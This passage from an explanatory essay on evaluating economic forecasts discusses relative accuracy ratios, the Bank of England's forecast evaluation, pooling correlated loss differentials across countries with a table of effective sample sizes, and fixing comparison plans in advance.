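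Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the majority vote is a descriptive summary that neither tests the results jointly nor controls the number of false findings. They also chart the full spread of ratios across series and plot 12-month rolling ratios for five important series. The rolling ratios repeatedly cross the line of equal accuracy. For the federal funds rate, MACROCAST was far ahead in 2008 and 2009 but far behind in 2022 and 2023, a change that the single ratio for the whole period does not show.

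Central banks face the same problem with fewer observations. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of three models and of outside forecasters. It gives relative RMSEs to one decimal place and marks significance at the 5 percent level, but omits intervals. A ratio above 1 favours the Bank. For unemployment, the autoregression's ratio is 0.3 in the current quarter, 0.8 a year ahead, 1.2 two years ahead and 1.3 three years ahead, so the ranking reverses between one and two years ahead.

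A few unusual quarters may partly explain the reversal. The Bank of England attributes part of its poor short-term record to repeated changes in the end date of the government's pandemic furlough scheme, but says its errors were also fairly large at other times. A second table without the furlough quarters would show how much of the reversal remains. It would also help to report the number of forecasts at each horizon. The latest three-year forecast that the Bank could evaluate dates from August 2022, which leaves at most 31 three-year forecasts, and no more than three of them cover periods that don't overlap. The Bank describes its accuracy at two and three years as broadly similar to the models', which is a fair account of the past ratios but weak evidence that the forecasts are equally good.

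The companion paper, *Learning from forecast errors* by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), comes closest to practical guidance from a central bank. It recommends comparing forecasts only with models that use the data available when the forecasts were made, and using several methods because no single one is likely to be conclusive. It also warns that standard evaluation methods need fairly long samples. The Bank has released its code and data, so outside economists can calculate the missing intervals.

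*Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) comes closer to the procedure described here, although it forecasts stock returns over the next 5 to 120 minutes. It compares 12 ways of choosing the training data and finds that the best one changes with the horizon. For five selected comparisons, it reports the average gain over 22 months, a 95 percent interval and the number of months won. At five minutes, a model trained on six months of data drawn mostly from the recent past beat one trained on the latest six months by an average of 0.58 points on a measure of rank correlation, with an interval of −0.01 to 1.23. Chalvatzis says that an interval containing zero does not establish equivalence, and that the best model at each horizon was chosen in hindsight.

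Only one of the five intervals, 0.03 to 0.63, excludes zero, and the study does not adjust for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni adjustment for all five comparisons would widen that interval to roughly −0.07 to 0.72. The method also treats the months as independent, which probably makes all the intervals too narrow.

### Pooling countries and variables

An economist with 40 quarters for one country can look for more evidence in other countries or other variables. How much this adds depends on how closely the loss differentials move together. If *n* series have equally variable differentials and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

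*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent series. The table gives this effective number.

| Series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 29 | 29 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 123 | 123 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of series cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, no matter how many the economist adds. When ρ is 0.3, going from 29 series to 123 barely increases the effective number.

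Suppose the worked row's differential of 0.54 is the average for 29 countries, and each country's differential has a standard error of 0.45. If the economist treats the countries as independent, the interval is 0.34 to 0.74, which looks decisive. If the correlation between countries is 0.3, the interval is −0.09 to 1.17. This is still more than 40 percent narrower than the interval for a single country, but it includes zero, so pooling has not settled the question.

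Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, found strong common movements of this kind in real forecasts. They compared the growth forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 and found little difference in accuracy. When they compared the IMF's inflation forecasts for 127 countries with a no-change forecast, they found significant differences in average accuracy, especially before the 2008 financial crisis. In both comparisons, shocks such as that crisis affected the loss differentials of many countries at once.

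The simplest way to allow for these shocks is to average the differentials across countries in each quarter and run a single DM test on the resulting series. Any common shock then shows up in the variance of that series. The series still has only 40 quarters, so the test needs the same small-sample critical values. Before averaging, the economist should divide each country's losses by the benchmark's MSE for that country, or the most volatile economies will dominate the average.

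A pooled test also compares only average accuracy, so it could show no difference even if a model is better for rich countries and worse for poor ones. Akgun and colleagues therefore offer a second test, which checks whether the forecasts are equally accurate within each of several groups of countries. Economists can group variables in the same way. For MACROCAST, an interval for the average gain in each of its eight categories, calculated from monthly averages, would have been more informative than a star.

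### Fixing the comparison in advance

Most of these safeguards work best if the economist writes down the choices before calculating any errors. A short, dated plan can list the target series and data vintage, the horizons and how they are counted, the specifications, the benchmark and the loss function. It should also include the variance method and bandwidth, the equivalence margin, and the rule for dropping influential quarters. The economist can still try other versions afterwards if the write-up labels them exploratory.

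A plan gives less protection when the data already exist, since even careful real-time studies use some hindsight. Carriero and colleagues trained their model only on simulated data and figures available at each date, but they acknowledge that their rules for transforming each series came from earlier work on the full revised sample.

The plan is most effective for quarters that have not happened yet. An economist who finds an apparent reversal could publish both models' specifications and the date of the final test now, then store the models' forecasts each quarter. Fixing the date matters because someone who tests every year and stops at the first significant result will find false differences more than 5 percent of the time.
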